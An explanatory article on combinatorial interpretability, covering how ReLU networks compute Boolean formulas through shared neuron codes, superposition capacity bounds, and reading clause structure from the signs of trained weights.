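# Combinatorial interpretability of neural networks

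## Features, shared neurons and sign patterns

Combinatorial interpretability is a method for explaining how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It identifies the sets of neurons that work together to compute each property of the input by checking whether the network's weights are positive or negative. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit introduced the method in April 2025 in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what each part of a network does. So far it has produced complete explanations only for small networks that compute logical formulas.

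### A neuron as a logic gate

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In these networks the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Let 1 stand for True and 0 for False. A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1, then computes logical AND:

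| x | y | x + y − 1 | ReLU(x + y − 1) | x AND y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the ReLU, no choice of weights and bias gives AND. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the values in the first and last rows add up to the same total as the values in the two middle rows, but for AND those totals are 1 and 0.

An AND of four variables works the same way with a bias of −3. Training tends to produce a looser version. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) describes it as a soft AND, ReLU(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − b), where b is the threshold learned in training. The paper gives b = 1 as the exact case, but that is the value for two variables, and four need b = 3. If b is below 3, the output is positive when only three of the four variables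 are true.

Most of the formulas in this line of work are ORs of such ANDs, a form that logicians call disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Each AND is a clause. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, give a typical one, with sixteen variables in four clauses:

(x₆ ∧ x₁₅ ∧ x₁₁ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₀ ∧ x₇) ∨ (x₁₂ ∧ x₅ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁₄ ∧ x₁ ∧ x₁₃ ∧ x₈)

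The network that learns the formula has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an output that takes a weighted sum of their activations. A person wiring the network by hand would give each clause its own hidden neuron, but training usually produces a less orderly arrangement.

### Features that share neurons

A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that a network represents or computes. For the formula above, "x₆ is true" and "the first clause holds" are both features. In a language model, a feature might be "this text is in French". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, so an analyst cannot simply label each neuron with one feature.

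The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The explanation dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data and found that they could represent more features than they had dimensions. When features share neurons, one feature can cause a false signal in another, which is called interference. Interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

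The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) works through the smallest example, which has two features and one number to store them in. The features f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. The estimate of f₁ is ReLU(h), and the estimate of f₂ is ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
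| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates are correct in three rows. In the last row the features cancel, so both are read as absent. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, this row has probability p², and the estimate of each feature explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of that feature's variance. This is about 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. Storing f₁ perfectly and always guessing 0 for f₂ would give an expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared scheme, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

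The choice of decoder matters as much as the sparsity of the features. A linear decoder, which can scale and shift h but has no ReLU, never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse they are. A poor linear probe score on h therefore does not show that the feature is missing.

Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, though, and rotating them back recovers the original arrangement. This is not superposition, because there are only as many features as neurons.

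### Storing is easier than computing

In the example above, the output features were the same as the input features. A working layer also has to compute new features, such as "x and y are both true", which is harder. Each new AND must go through a ReLU. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more ANDs than it has neurons, so several ANDs must go through the same ReLU.

Suppose one neuron, computing ReLU(x + y + z + w − 1), is used to detect both (x AND y) and (z AND w). It correctly outputs 1 when only x and y are true, but it also outputs 1 when only x and z are true, even though neither AND holds. Later layers can't distinguish these two cases from this neuron's output alone.

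*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, September 2024) examines how wide a network must be to compute with features that share neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, it shows that the width needed to store Boolean features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the width needed to compute certain families of them grows roughly with the square root of that number.

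### What to look for in a trained network

In a large trained network nobody knows the features beforehand, so an analyst has to decide what sort of part to look for.

Most methods look for directions in activation space. On each input, one can treat the outputs of a layer's neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in this space, and that the point is the sum of the directions of the active features. The analyst records activations on many inputs and fits a list of directions to them, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A transcoder instead learns to approximate a layer's output from its input. The explanation describes when each direction is active, preferably with evidence that editing the direction changes the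 network's output as one would expect from the description.

Parameter decomposition writes a network's trained weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. An explanation then lists the components and what each one does. These components are parts of the weights, whereas a direction is a pattern in the activations that the weights produce.

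Combinatorial interpretability also starts from the weights. It sorts the entries of the weight matrices and biases by sign, then looks for sets of neurons on which the weights from one feature's inputs have matching signs. It does this without recording activations or training an extra network. The goal is a complete explanation of which neurons encode which clause, how the output layer combines the clauses, and why the network makes the errors it does.

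Reading codes from a weight matrix requires knowing what each column stands for. In a Boolean network with labelled inputs, the labels provide this information. In a deep network, the inputs to a middle layer are themselves mixtures of unknown features. Bebchuk and Shavit, who say that the relevant feature families in their setting are known in advance, expect that larger networks may first need approximate feature dictionaries of the kind sparse autoencoders produce. If so, the combinatorial method would depend on a rival method to identify the features.

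### Feature channel coding

The sign-reading is based on the theory of feature channel coding. In this theory, a network sends all the inputs of a feature to the same set of neurons and computes the feature on every neuron in that set. The set is called the feature's feature channel code, or code for short. Different features have different codes, but the codes overlap, so individual neurons are polysemantic and the features interfere.

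A small hand-made case shows why this helps. Take four hidden neurons and six ANDs of two variables each, twelve variables in all. Four neurons form six different pairs, so give each AND its own pair as a code:

| Feature | a ∧ a′ | b ∧ b′ | c ∧ c′ | d ∧ d′ | e ∧ e′ | f ∧ f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

Every variable has weight 1 on the two neurons of its code and weight 0 elsewhere, and every neuron has bias −1. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(a + a′ + b + b′ + c + c′ − 1), so its output alone is as ambiguous as that of the shared neuron described earlier. If only a and a′ are true, neurons 1 and 2 both output 1. If only a and b are true, neuron 1 still outputs 1, but neuron 2 receives only a and neuron 3 receives only b, so both output 0. A later neuron that computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the outputs of neurons 1 and 2, recovers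 a ∧ a′ exactly. The same method recovers the other five conjunctions.

So four neurons compute six ANDs without error, as long as at most two variables are true at once. With three, the scheme can fail. For example, if a, b and d are true, neurons 1, 2 and 3 all output 1, and the later layer marks three false ANDs as true. An analyst with only the weights could still recover the whole design, because two variables belong to the same AND exactly when their positive weights are on the same neurons.

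Trained networks use negative weights too. A hidden neuron with a positive output weight supplies evidence for True and is called a positive witness. One with a negative output weight supplies evidence for False and is called a negative witness. Kodama and colleagues describe negative witnesses as correctives that suppress the spurious activity of variables that belong to no satisfied clause. A neuron's sign pattern for a clause consists of the signs of its weights on that clause's variables. For clauses of four variables, Bebchuk and Shavit mainly find four positive signs (4P) on positive witnesses and three negative signs with one positive (3N1P) on negative witnesses.

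In the second pattern, with weights of 1, −1, −1 and −1 and no bias, the neuron outputs 1 when only the first variable is true, and the output layer subtracts that from the score for True. When all four variables are true, which satisfies the clause, the sum is −2, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output layer subtracts nothing.

This differs from the familiar claim that features are almost-orthogonal directions, close enough to right angles that each feature barely disturbs the others. In the four-neuron case, a and a′ have exactly the same weights, so their directions coincide. They have to, because otherwise no neuron would receive both and compute their AND. The directions of a and b, which belong to different ANDs, are only 60 degrees apart, and the scheme still works. The two views also differ under rotation. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, so a claim about angles still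 holds, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so spreading a code over different neurons changes the computation. *Cracking the code*, a blog post that accompanied Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), presents the approach as a move from the geometry of activations to the logic circuits inside the network.

The two views are compatible up to a point. One can always write a code as a direction, and codes that share few neurons are nearly orthogonal. The coding hypothesis adds a claim about which features share a direction and why, which anyone with the weights can check. It is less clear how widely the hypothesis holds. The abstract of *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version listed for 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents it as a theory of how networks compute Boolean expressions, one that "potentially underlies" other kinds of computation. MIT CSAIL's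 (2026) announcement of a talk by Shavit under the same title, scheduled for 14 April 2026, fairly describes the method as a sandbox.

### Six levels of claim

To say that someone has "found a feature" can mean anything from a successful statistical prediction to a working account of the mechanism. Shi and colleagues separate six levels:

| Level | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them. |
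| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, reads the feature's value back to within a stated error. |
| L3, identification | The analyst recovers the feature's direction itself from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale. |
| L4, functional substitution | The rest of the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activations. |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
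| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the internal and outward effects of changes to which nobody fitted it. |

Meeting one of these levels does not always imply meeting the ones below it. An analyst can read a feature's value accurately without finding its true direction (L2 without L3). A substitute can preserve the network's behaviour while computing it differently (L4 without L6).

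Shi and colleagues state the third level in terms of directions in activation space, so it must be adapted for a method that reads weights. The nearest equivalent is to identify the correct neurons for each clause from the weights alone. In a Boolean network, one can check the answer because the experimenter chose the formula. L6 requires predictions about an altered network. If someone deletes neuron 1 from the four-neuron example and leaves the later layer unchanged, one can predict from the codes that a ∧ a′, b ∧ b′ and c ∧ c′ will never register as true and that the other three ANDs will work as before.

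## A proven design for computing many ANDs with few neurons

The four-neuron example computed six ANDs without error, but six is only slightly more than the number of neurons, and the codes had to be chosen by hand. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a design in which the number of neurons grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of ANDs. Adler and Shavit also proved that no design built from square weight matrices can do much better if it must work for every possible list of ANDs.

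### The task

The network is given m Boolean variables and must compute m′ ANDs, each of two variables. It must compute them all at once, using layers of n neurons, where n is smaller than m′. The input encodes the variables in superposition, as n numbers instead of m. The output must also encode the answers as n numbers, so that another block of layers can take them as input. The same conditions hold in a middle layer of a deep network.

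In the basic design, at most two variables are true at a time. Some limit of this kind is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit the complexity theorist Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer that computed such ANDs in even slight superposition, without any such limit, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, an unproven assumption about how fast a computer can find perpendicular pairs among Boolean vectors.

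### A random code for each AND

The simplest case is a list in which every variable belongs to only one AND. The computation then has five steps.

1. Decode the inputs. Each variable has its own random set of neurons in the incoming layer, and the average value on that set serves as an estimate of the variable. A true variable gets an estimate of about 1. A false one gets a small positive number, because its set overlaps a little with the sets of the true variables.
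2. Route the inputs. Each AND has a random code in the hidden layer, and its two variables connect to that code as in the four-neuron example.
3. Apply a bias of −1 and the ReLU, so that every neuron of the code computes the AND.
4. Read the code. The average output over the neurons of the code is the score of the AND.
5. Encode the answers. Each AND has a fresh random set of neurons in the next layer, and its score goes to all of them.

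Steps 1 and 4 produce lists of m estimates and m′ scores, which are longer than the n neurons can hold. The finished network never writes these lists out. Steps 1 and 2 are both linear, so the designer multiplies their matrices together in advance, and does the same for steps 4 and 5. What remains is two n-by-n matrices:

x₁ = ReLU(W₁ ReLU(W₀x₀ − 1))

Here x₀ holds the variables in superposition and x₁ holds the answers. Small errors remain in x₁, and two ReLU steps remove them. The first computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4) on every neuron, and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). They turn any value of 1/4 or less into exactly 0 and any value of 3/4 or more into exactly 1. Errors therefore do not build up from one block to the next, so a designer can chain as many blocks as the computation requires.

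A random draw of codes can produce errors, so Adler and Shavit test the network on every pair of true variables and draw new codes if any answer is wrong. The finished network contains no randomness and is correct on all permitted inputs.

### How long a code should be

Suppose each code consists of k neurons chosen at random from n. Two codes then share k²/n neurons on average. If one variable from each of two different ANDs is true, only the shared neurons output 1. Neither AND holds, yet each gets a score equal to the number of shared neurons divided by k. With a cutoff of one half, the network gives a false positive whenever the two codes share at least half their neurons. When one AND does hold, its whole code is active, so the other AND gets the same score from the shared neurons.

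The next table shows this calculation for 1,000 ANDs on 200 neurons. There are 499,500 pairs of codes, and the last column gives the expected number that share at least half their neurons.

| Neurons per code (k) | Average overlap (k²/n) | Overlap as a share of the code | Expected number of bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1% | 9,965 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 2% | 891 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 4% | 35 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 8% | 1.1 |
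| 32 | 5.12 | 16% | 0.26 |
| 64 | 20.5 | 32% | 102 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 278,000 |

Two-neuron codes are prone to errors because a single shared neuron is half the code. Longer codes share more neurons on average, but an error requires many more shared neurons, and random overlaps rarely exceed their average by that much. At 32 neurons per code, at least 74% of random draws contain no pair of codes that overlap enough to cause an error. With even longer codes, the average overlap approaches half the code, and errors become more common again.

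The table assumes that the variables arrive cleanly. In the full task they are in superposition, and this costs far more neurons. With two true variables, and incoming sets that also have k neurons, the estimate of a false variable averages 2k/n. Each hidden neuron takes in about 2m′k/n variables. The false input to a neuron therefore averages

(2m′k/n) × (2k/n) = 4m′k²/n²

With 200 neurons and k = 32, this average is about 100, while a true variable contributes only 1, so 200 neurons are far too few. Bringing the average down to 1/4 requires n = 4k√m′. The code length k must also grow roughly with log m′, because more ANDs mean more pairs of codes that could clash. So n grows on the order of √m′ log m′, the rate that Adler and Shavit prove.

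Because of the constants, the design saves neurons only when there are many ANDs to compute. With ten-neuron codes, the formula gives about 1,265 neurons for 1,000 ANDs, which is more than one per AND. For a million ANDs, it gives about 40,000 neurons, or 25 ANDs per neuron. Even that is optimistic, because the formula controls only the average noise, and a network that never makes errors has to work even when the noise is at its worst.

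### Variables that belong to many ANDs

Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of outputs it can affect. An output counts if flipping the input changes it for at least one setting of the other inputs. For a list of ANDs, feature influence is the number of ANDs that contain the input.

High influence breaks the design above. A variable in t ANDs has positive weights on t codes, or about tk neurons. Two unrelated true variables then share about (tk)²/n neurons, all of which fire falsely. If n is k√m′, this comes to t²k/√m′, which reaches k, the size of a whole code, when t equals the fourth root of m′. That cutoff is 10 for a list of 10,000 ANDs and about 32 for a list of a million. Adler and Shavit call variables up to the cutoff light and those above it heavy, and they treat each kind of AND separately:

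- If both variables are light, the AND gets its own random code, as described above.
- If both are heavy, each variable gets a random code of its own, whatever ANDs it belongs to, and the network reads the AND on the neurons that the two codes share. With 10,000 ANDs, each heavy variable covers a tenth of the neurons and any two share about a hundredth. There is room for such long codes because heavy variables are scarce. The list has 20,000 places to fill and each heavy variable takes more than ten, so there are fewer than 2,000 of them.
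- If one is heavy and the other light, the heavy variable has its own random code and the light one connects to a random selection of the neurons that its heavy partners use. Variables in more than √m′ ANDs would still cause too much noise. For these the design adds a neuron that fires when two of them are true at once and shuts down this whole part of the network. The part for heavy pairs computes their AND instead.

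Whether variables are light or heavy affects how an analyst can read codes from weights. For light variables, the design assigns each AND a code, made up of neurons on which both inputs have matching weights. For heavy variables, the AND is computed on the neurons where two unrelated codes happen to overlap, so an analyst looking for one code per AND would miss them. Adler and Shavit write that the light case covers most real-world situations, but they don't measure influence in real networks. Their later work with Alistarh found light-style codes in small trained networks.

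Two extensions bring the design closer to the formulas in this line of work. The first computes a four-variable clause by ANDing two pairs of variables and then ANDing the results. The second allows three variables to be true. It makes many copies of the problem, arranged in pairs, and assigns each variable at random to one copy in every pair. With enough copies, any two of the three true variables share a copy that doesn't contain the third. Detector neurons switch off the copies that contain all three. For v true variables, this multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m, which for ten true variables is about 10,000 before the logarithm. Adler and Shavit list this exponential growth as a limitation.

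### Counting the possible tasks

Adler and Shavit use a counting argument to determine whether a better design could use far fewer neurons. An architecture is a fixed arrangement of neurons, and only its weights determine which list of ANDs it computes. Different lists need different settings of the weights, so there must be at least as many settings as lists.

Take 1,000 variables and 1,000 ANDs. There are 499,500 possible pairs of variables, and the number of ordered lists of 1,000 different pairs is

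499,500 × 499,499 × … × 498,501 ≈ 2¹⁸⁹²⁹

The weights must therefore hold about 18,900 bits. If the weights form one n-by-n matrix with 8 bits per weight, then 8n² must be at least 18,929, so n must be at least 49. The same calculation gives a minimum of 179 neurons for 10,000 variables and 10,000 ANDs, and about 2,200 for a million of each.

In general the weights need a number of bits of order m′ log m′. With square matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of neurons is then at least of order √(m′ log m′). Turned around, n neurons can compute at most order n²/log n features. The explicit design reaches order n²/log² n, so a single logarithmic factor separates the best known design from the limit. (The abstract of the paper prints the design's cost as √(m′ log m′), which would close the gap completely, but the theorems in the body prove √m′ log m′.)

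Much of the bit count comes from the order of the answers. If the network may output its 1,000 answers in any order, the count drops to about 10,400 bits and the minimum to 37 neurons. But the order matters, because a later layer must be able to identify each answer.

The bound also holds for networks that make some errors. When at most two variables are true, most inputs satisfy none of the ANDs, so a network that always returns zeros would be right on nearly all inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore test the network only on the m′ inputs that each make one AND true. They keep the set of ANDs fixed, vary the order, and select orders that differ in enough places that the network's outputs still identify the order it was built for, even when some outputs are wrong. For 1,000 ANDs and errors on 10% of the test inputs, at least 800! such orders exist. Telling them apart takes about 6,570 bits,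 or 29 neurons at 8 bits per weight.

### Why storing is so much cheaper

The same kind of counting explains the gap between storing features and computing them. Suppose two features out of a million are active. There are about 500 billion possible pairs, so 39 bits are enough to record which pair is active. A list of a million ANDs over a million variables takes about 39 million bits. A layer's activations only have to encode the active pair, which changes with every input, whereas the weights have to encode the list of ANDs.

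Logarithmic width is enough to store features because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result on fitting nearly perpendicular directions into few dimensions. Adler and Shavit say their work was the first to rule out networks that compute exponentially many features in superposition. The number of features a layer can store is therefore a poor guide to how many it can compute.

They also conclude that pruning a network or rounding its weights cannot shrink it below order m′ log m′ bits if the compressed version must still be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs.

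### What the lower bound leaves open

The bound applies to an architecture that can compute every list in a class, and the theorem concerns almost all of those lists, but it gives no minimum for any single list. For example, a list that pairs variable 1 with variable 2, variable 3 with variable 4, and so on can be described in one line, and an architecture built only for that list might need very few bits of weights. Similarly, a string of a million zeros is easy to compress, even though nearly all long strings can't be compressed much.

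A trained network computes one function, and the world that function describes has plenty of regularity. So one cannot calculate how many features a language model computes by applying the formula to its number of weights. At best, the formula gives an upper limit, and only for features that resemble a random list of ANDs.

Adler and Shavit sketch how the counting argument might extend to language models. If training the same architecture on many sufficiently different shuffles of one text corpus always produced networks that disagree on a large share of inputs, the argument would apply, and a corpus of r words would require on the order of r log r bits of weights. They do not attempt to prove this premise, and it is not obviously true, because two networks trained on differently shuffled text might well learn much the same word frequencies and little else.

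The step from bits to neurons also assumes that all the weights fit into n-by-n matrices. Without that assumption, a very narrow layer can compute an enormous number of ANDs.

### Every pair at once

The clearest example is the universal AND in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which computes the AND of every pair among m variables. They first consider inputs without superposition, where each variable has its own input. Each neuron connects with weight 1 to a random subset of the variables and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two variables in its subset are true. To read the AND of two variables, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

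Suppose there are 1,000 variables and 10,000 neurons, and each variable connects to a random tenth of the neurons. Any two variables then share about 100 neurons. If both are true, all 100 output 1 and the score is 1. If only one of them is true, along with an unrelated variable, only the 10 or so shared neurons that also connect to the unrelated variable fire, and the score is about 0.1. If two unrelated variables are true instead, the score is about 0.01. All 499,500 ANDs can therefore be read from 10,000 neurons. Because every score depends only on how random subsets overlap, the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of log m.

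This does not contradict the counting bound, because all the information about which AND is which lies outside the layer, in the weights used to read the answers. Each of the 499,500 ANDs has its own list of 10,000 such weights.

Hänni and colleagues then put the variables into superposition. Their theorem here gives a width of order √m, up to logarithms, though their abstract gives m^(2/3). In either case, the answers are only approximate. They require some fixed weighted sum of the activations to be within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. They chose this standard over separability, which only requires the sum to be higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. Separable features can lie so close to the boundary that no further layer can compute their AND.

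In a deep network, each layer takes in the errors of the last and may amplify them. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with error-correction layers, which reduce errors of about 1/√n in the features. An error-correction layer can do this for up to order n^1.5 features, again ignoring logarithms, which sets the capacity of the whole network. A circuit with m gates per layer and L layers needs a network of width about m^(2/3) and depth 2L, if the number of active features stays constant. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse, whereas Adler and Shavit's guarantee covers every permitted input.

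The paper's most surprising result is that an untrained layer can approximate ANDs. The layer has no bias, and its weights are drawn from a normal distribution. For any two variables, the neurons can be split into those where the two weights have the same sign and those where the signs differ. If the weights have standard deviation 1 and both variables are true, the first group outputs 0.80 on average and the second 0.33. If only one variable is true, both groups average 0.40. The difference between the two averages, suitably scaled, therefore approximates the AND of the two variables, and the error shrinks as the layer gets wider.

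So a linear probe can find the AND of any two features in a wide random layer, even if the network never uses that AND. Hänni and colleagues conclude that successful probing is weak evidence that a model uses a concept, and they extend this caution to features found by sparse autoencoders. Sign-reading also calls for caution, because two variables in a random layer have weights of the same sign on about half the neurons. Matching signs are therefore not evidence of structure until an analyst has compared their frequency with the chance rate.

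### Approximate reading and thresholds

Adler and Shavit reach nearly n² features per layer, and Hänni and colleagues reach n^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million features would take 1,000 neurons in the first scheme and 10,000 in the second. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, attribute the difference to what each scheme passes from one stage to the next.

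Suppose F features share n neurons and a linear readout returns exactly 1 for any feature that is active alone. The false signal that one feature causes in another, squared and averaged over all pairs, is then at least

W = (F − n) / (n(F − 1))

For F much larger than n this is about 1/n, so the typical false signal is at least about 1/√n for any choice of directions. A network that keeps its features in approximate linear form has this error at every stage, and its correction layers must tolerate it. Borobia and colleagues trace the n^1.5 figure to the amount of error that those layers can provably tolerate. This figure is the capacity of one construction, and nobody has shown that it is a limit for approximate schemes in general.

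A threshold removes the error completely as long as the total false signal stays below one half. Consider a million features in random directions on 1,000 neurons, with four of them active. The false signal in an inactive feature is typically about 0.06, and one half is about eight standard deviations away, so a threshold almost certainly gets all million answers right. Yet a linear readout of the same activations has a much larger squared error than answering 0 for every feature. By the formula that Borobia and colleagues derive, the readout's squared errors over all the features add up to at least 3,996 on average, compared with 4 for answering 0.

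Thresholding a million features separately would take a million units, which would defeat the purpose of superposition. Adler and Shavit avoid this because their code for each feature is a set of neurons. The correct value of each neuron is 0 or 1, so they can threshold the n neurons without decoding the features.

Low average interference does not guarantee readability either. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme case in which each neuron carries two features in the same way. With 1,000 neurons and 2,000 features, the average interference is as low as the formula permits, yet no decoder can tell which of the two features on a neuron is active.

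It is uncertain whether large trained networks correct their errors between layers. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which small changes to the activations hardly altered the output. A network that corrects errors would behave that way, but Hänni and colleagues call the finding only weak evidence. Both constructions also depend on features being sparse, and they consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are.

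## A 16-neuron network whose formula can be read from its weights

In their 2024 design, Adler and Shavit chose the codes themselves. Their paper left open whether gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, would produce such codes on its own. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit studied this question in 2025 with a network small enough to print in full.

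The network has 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. The hidden neurons have biases and the output has none, which makes 288 numbers in all. A function called the sigmoid squeezes the output's total into the range from 0 to 1, so that a positive total gives a value above one half, which counts as True. The network had to learn eight ANDs joined by OR:

(x₃ ∧ x₁₁) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₀ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₁₂) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₁₅) ∨ (x₈ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₁₄)

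Adler, Alistarh and Shavit paired the 16 variables at random, using each exactly once. There are 2,027,025 such pairings. They then drew 30,000 random training inputs, each with two to six true variables and an even chance of making the formula True or False. Only 14,876 different inputs have that many true variables, so many appeared more than once in the training set. They trained the network for 2,000 passes through it.

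### Reading the codes

The first-layer weights form a grid with one row per hidden neuron and one column per variable. Positive weights are coloured blue and negative ones red. In the grid's original order, it is hard to see anything except that neuron 2 contributes little, but two rearrangements make the grid readable.

The first is to put the columns of paired variables side by side, so that column 3 is next to column 11, column 9 next to column 13, and so on. Neighbouring columns now agree in many rows, though not in all. The second is to keep only the positive witnesses, the neurons with a positive output weight. In these rows the two columns of every pair are nearly identical, and the neurons on which a pair has positive weights are its code. Three of the eight codes are:

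| Clause | Neurons in the code |
|---|---|
| x₃ ∧ x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ ∧ x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ ∧ x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Every positive witness also has a clearly negative bias, as a soft AND requires.

These codes overlap more than the hand-built design would allow. The first and third share neurons 6, 10 and 15, which is half of one code and more than half of the other. In the 2024 design, with its cutoff of one half, an overlap that large produces a false positive. The trained network can work despite this overlap because it also has negative witnesses.

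### A True input and a False input

Suppose only x₃ and x₁₁ are true, which satisfies the first clause. All six neurons of the code receive two positive weights, enough to overcome their negative biases, and their positive output weights raise the total. Neuron 3 is a negative witness with a positive weight on x₃ and a negative weight on x₁₁. These weights largely cancel, so neuron 3 subtracts little from the total, and the network returns True.

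Suppose instead that x₃ and x₄ are true. They belong to different clauses, so the formula is False, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, and both of these fire. Neuron 4 has positive weights on the variables of four clauses (x₃ ∧ x₁₁, x₀ ∧ x₄, x₇ ∧ x₁₅ and x₁ ∧ x₁₄), and its output is about the same as it was for the True input. The other four neurons in the code of x₃ receive no positive weight from x₄, so the evidence for True is much weaker. Neuron 3 has positive weights on both x₃ and x₄, so this time it fires strongly, and its negative output weight offsets the contributions of neurons 0 and 4.

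This network could not output False without its negative witnesses. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero and the output has no bias term, so only a neuron with a negative output weight can bring the total below zero. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit note that the importance of negative witnesses varies with the problem, and an output bias would partly replace them.

They describe the negative witnesses as essentially computing XOR, which is true when exactly one of two variables is true. A variable that appears without its partner is then evidence for False. One ReLU neuron can detect only one of the two XOR cases. ReLU(x₃ − x₁₁) is 1 when x₃ is true and x₁₁ is false, and 0 otherwise, so detecting x₁₁ without x₃ takes a second neuron with the signs reversed. For example, if x₁₁ and x₄ are the two true variables, their weights on neuron 3 have opposite signs, and another negative witness probably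 has to supply the evidence for False.

The training data affect how many neurons of each kind develop. Because hidden outputs are never negative, training on a True example never lowers an output weight, and training on a False example never raises one. When Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks on data with 90% True examples, very few neurons became negative witnesses.

### Recovering the pairs without the formula

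Sorting the columns requires knowing the formula, since nobody would think to put column 3 next to column 11 otherwise. The sorted grid therefore confirms that the codes exist but doesn't show that an analyst could have found them. For that, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit used a short algorithm:

1. Replace every first-layer weight with its absolute value.
2. Compute the correlation between each column and every other column.
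3. Take the column with the highest correlation as the partner.

Step 1 takes absolute values because partners tend to have opposite signs on negative witnesses. Suppose two partners have weights 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, 2, 0, −2 on four neurons, the last of which is a negative witness. Their correlation is only 0.17, but after step 1 the columns are identical and the correlation is 1. Discarding the signs is slightly odd in a demonstration of a method based on them, and an analyst still needs them afterwards to read off the codes.

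Adler, Alistarh and Shavit tested the algorithm on hidden layers of several sizes, with formulas sized to match, and on training sets of several sizes. For each combination, they trained networks on ten random formulas, measured each network's error on new inputs, and counted how many pairings the algorithm got right. The algorithm almost always recovered the whole formula when there was roughly enough training data for the network to learn it, as judged by a small error on new inputs.

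Chance cannot explain this result. With 16 variables, a random guess at one variable's partner is right once in 15 tries.

The algorithm gives every variable exactly one partner, so it assumes that all clauses are pairs and that each variable appears once. If a variable belonged to two ANDs, its column would mix two codes, and the best match could reveal only one of its partners. In a clause of four variables, the best match would be only one of a variable's three partners. The algorithm also returns partners for an untrained matrix, where there are none to find. Some errors can be detected because the matches disagree. For example, if column 11 is the best match for column 3 but column 3 is not the best match for column 11, at least one answer is wrong.

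One could also find this formula without looking at the weights, by testing the network on all 120 inputs with exactly two true variables. The eight on which an accurate network returns True correspond to the eight clauses. The weights also show which neurons carry each clause and why some False inputs come closer than others to being mistaken for True ones.

### Negated variables

A clause can also require a variable to be false, as in a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ ¬d. A single neuron computes this with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −2. It outputs 1 when a, b and c are true and d is false, and 0 otherwise. A negated variable therefore needs negative weights on the neurons where the other variables in its clause have positive ones, and an analyst who looks only for matching positive weights will miss it. Comparing absolute values would still group the columns for the clause's variables, but the analyst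 would need the signs to identify the negated one.

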